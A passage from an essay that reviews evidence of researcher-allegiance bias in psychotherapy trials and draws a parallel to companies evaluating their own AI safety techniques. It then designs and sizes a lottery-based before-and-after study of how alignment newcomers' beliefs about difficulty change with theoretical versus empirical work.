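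Zimmerman and Marcus (2024), in *Does Researcher Allegiance Bias Outcomes in Psychotherapy Research?*, found 19 pairs of studies in which researchers with opposite preferences had compared the same two therapies for the same disorder. They counted a pair as evidence of bias if each team found its own favourite superior, or if one did and the other found no difference. Ten of the 19 pairs fitted this pattern. *ALLEGIANCE ASSOCIATION OR BIAS?* (Zimmerman, 2021), an earlier dissertation on the same pairs, rated allegiance using web searches as well as the study reports. Five of the seven best-matched pairs fitted the pattern, while the results of a minority of all the pairs looked more like true differences between therapies.

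Some pairs would fit by chance. Suppose therapy A is better, and a trial of the usual size has a 50% chance of detecting this. Then, even without bias, in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of pairs, or about five of the 19, the team that prefers A will find it superior and the team that prefers B will find no difference. Ten is well above five, so the result still suggests bias, but probably in fewer than ten pairs.

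Allegiance seems to matter most when investigators control how therapists deliver the treatment. In *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy*, Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues (2015) examined 240 trials that compared a therapy with something else, such as usual care or a waiting list. The odds ratio in the therapy's favour was 1.31 times as large when an investigator had an allegiance to it (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66). This factor was 2.39 when an investigator had both developed the therapy and trained or supervised the therapists. It was 1.54 in trials where nobody checked that therapists delivered the treatment properly, and 0.99 where somebody did. These last two figures are too uncertain to establish that checking accounts for the difference. Dragioti and colleagues also found no clear effect for cognitive behavioural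 therapy.

Careful design may prevent the problem. Wilson, Wilfley and colleagues (2011), in *Allegiance Bias and Therapist Effects*, tested three treatments for binge eating disorder at several sites, with investigators who had different allegiances. The treatments' relative success did not differ by site. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* describes a related remedy, in which supporters of each therapy plan and supervise their own part of the trial.

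Together, these studies provide moderately good evidence that researchers' preferences can influence results, even in a field with random assignment and standard measures of symptoms. In prosaic alignment, a company may invent a safety technique, train the model with it and choose the tests, much like a psychologist who develops a therapy and trains the therapists. The company could then overestimate how well its technique works, and so underestimate how hard alignment is. Outside testers who try to make the model misbehave could reduce this risk.

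The parallel for agent foundations is weaker. A theorist's preferences can affect which obstacles seem important, though they can't make an invalid proof valid. No trial measures this effect, and outside testers can't check for it.

### A before-and-after study of newcomers

Training programmes for alignment researchers could study the question more directly. They already take in groups of newcomers and place them on projects, so they could ask about beliefs before placement and again a year later. A reasonable procedure would be as follows:

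1. After admission, but before placement, each newcomer spreads their credence over the levels of Olah's scale for one precisely described outcome. They answer a separate question about P(doom), and forecast some results that other researchers will publish during the year.
2. Each newcomer says whether they would prefer a theoretical or an empirical project, and how strongly.
3. Organisers give people with strong preferences what they want, and place the others by lottery.
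4. Everyone answers the same questions about difficulty and P(doom) a year later, including people who have left the programme or the field.

Asking newcomers after admission removes the temptation to give answers that might help them get in. An outsider should hold the answers, because newcomers might otherwise try to please a supervisor. The lottery makes it possible to test whether method changes belief. Both groups would live through the same year of AI news, so an event that worried everyone equally would not create a difference between them.

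The explanations for the link between belief and method predict different results.

| Explanation | Before placement | A year later, among people placed by lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Belief drives method | People who prefer theory already think alignment harder | No gap between the two groups |
| Method drives belief | Beliefs don't depend on preference | The theory group thinks alignment harder |
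| Each drives the other | People who prefer theory already think alignment harder | The theory group also thinks alignment harder |
| A common cause | People who prefer theory think alignment harder, but not when compared with people of similar training and expectations | No gap |
| Selective departure | Any pattern | A gap among those who stayed, but not when leavers are included |

A study like this would need more people than one might expect. Suppose the outcome is each person's credence that alignment is at the Apollo level or harder, answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, and a person's two answers have a correlation of 0.7. The part of the second answer that the first cannot predict then has a standard deviation of

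25 × √(1 − 0.7²) ≈ 17.9 points.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, each lottery group would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 17.9² / 10² ≈ 50 people.

Without the first round of answers, each group would need nearly 100 people. Even 50 would be hard to recruit for theory because so few people work on it, so several programmes would probably have to pool their newcomers over a few years. With only 15 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more. That is roughly a third of the gap between MIRI and other employers in Bensinger's survey, though he asked a different question.

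The immigration dispute is a good reason for people from both schools to agree on the analysis before anyone sees the answers. They should settle which projects count as theory, which adjustments to make and how to treat missing answers. Otherwise, how a few ambiguous projects are classified could decide the result.

The lottery cannot test whether belief drives method. That would require changing people's beliefs and then observing what work they chose. Beliefs about AI risk are hard to change, and neither Field's short passages nor FRI's eight weeks of debate changed them much. The study would instead have to test whether early beliefs predict preferences, and ask about mathematical training and expectations about AI to check whether these influence both.

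A newcomer placed on a theory project also gets a theorist as a supervisor and theorists as colleagues, so a difference in beliefs between the groups after a year might come from those people rather than from the work. Organisers could partly separate the two effects by placing some newcomers on empirical projects with very pessimistic supervisors, such as experimenters who used to work at MIRI. People willing to enter a lottery may also have weaker convictions than most, and a year may be too short to change anyone's beliefs much.

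If the theory group became more pessimistic, critics would attribute the change to bias and theorists would attribute it to learning. The first-round forecasts could help distinguish the two if newcomers made a new set at the end of the year. If the people whose beliefs changed most also became better at predicting new results, that would be some evidence that they had learned something, at least about current systems.
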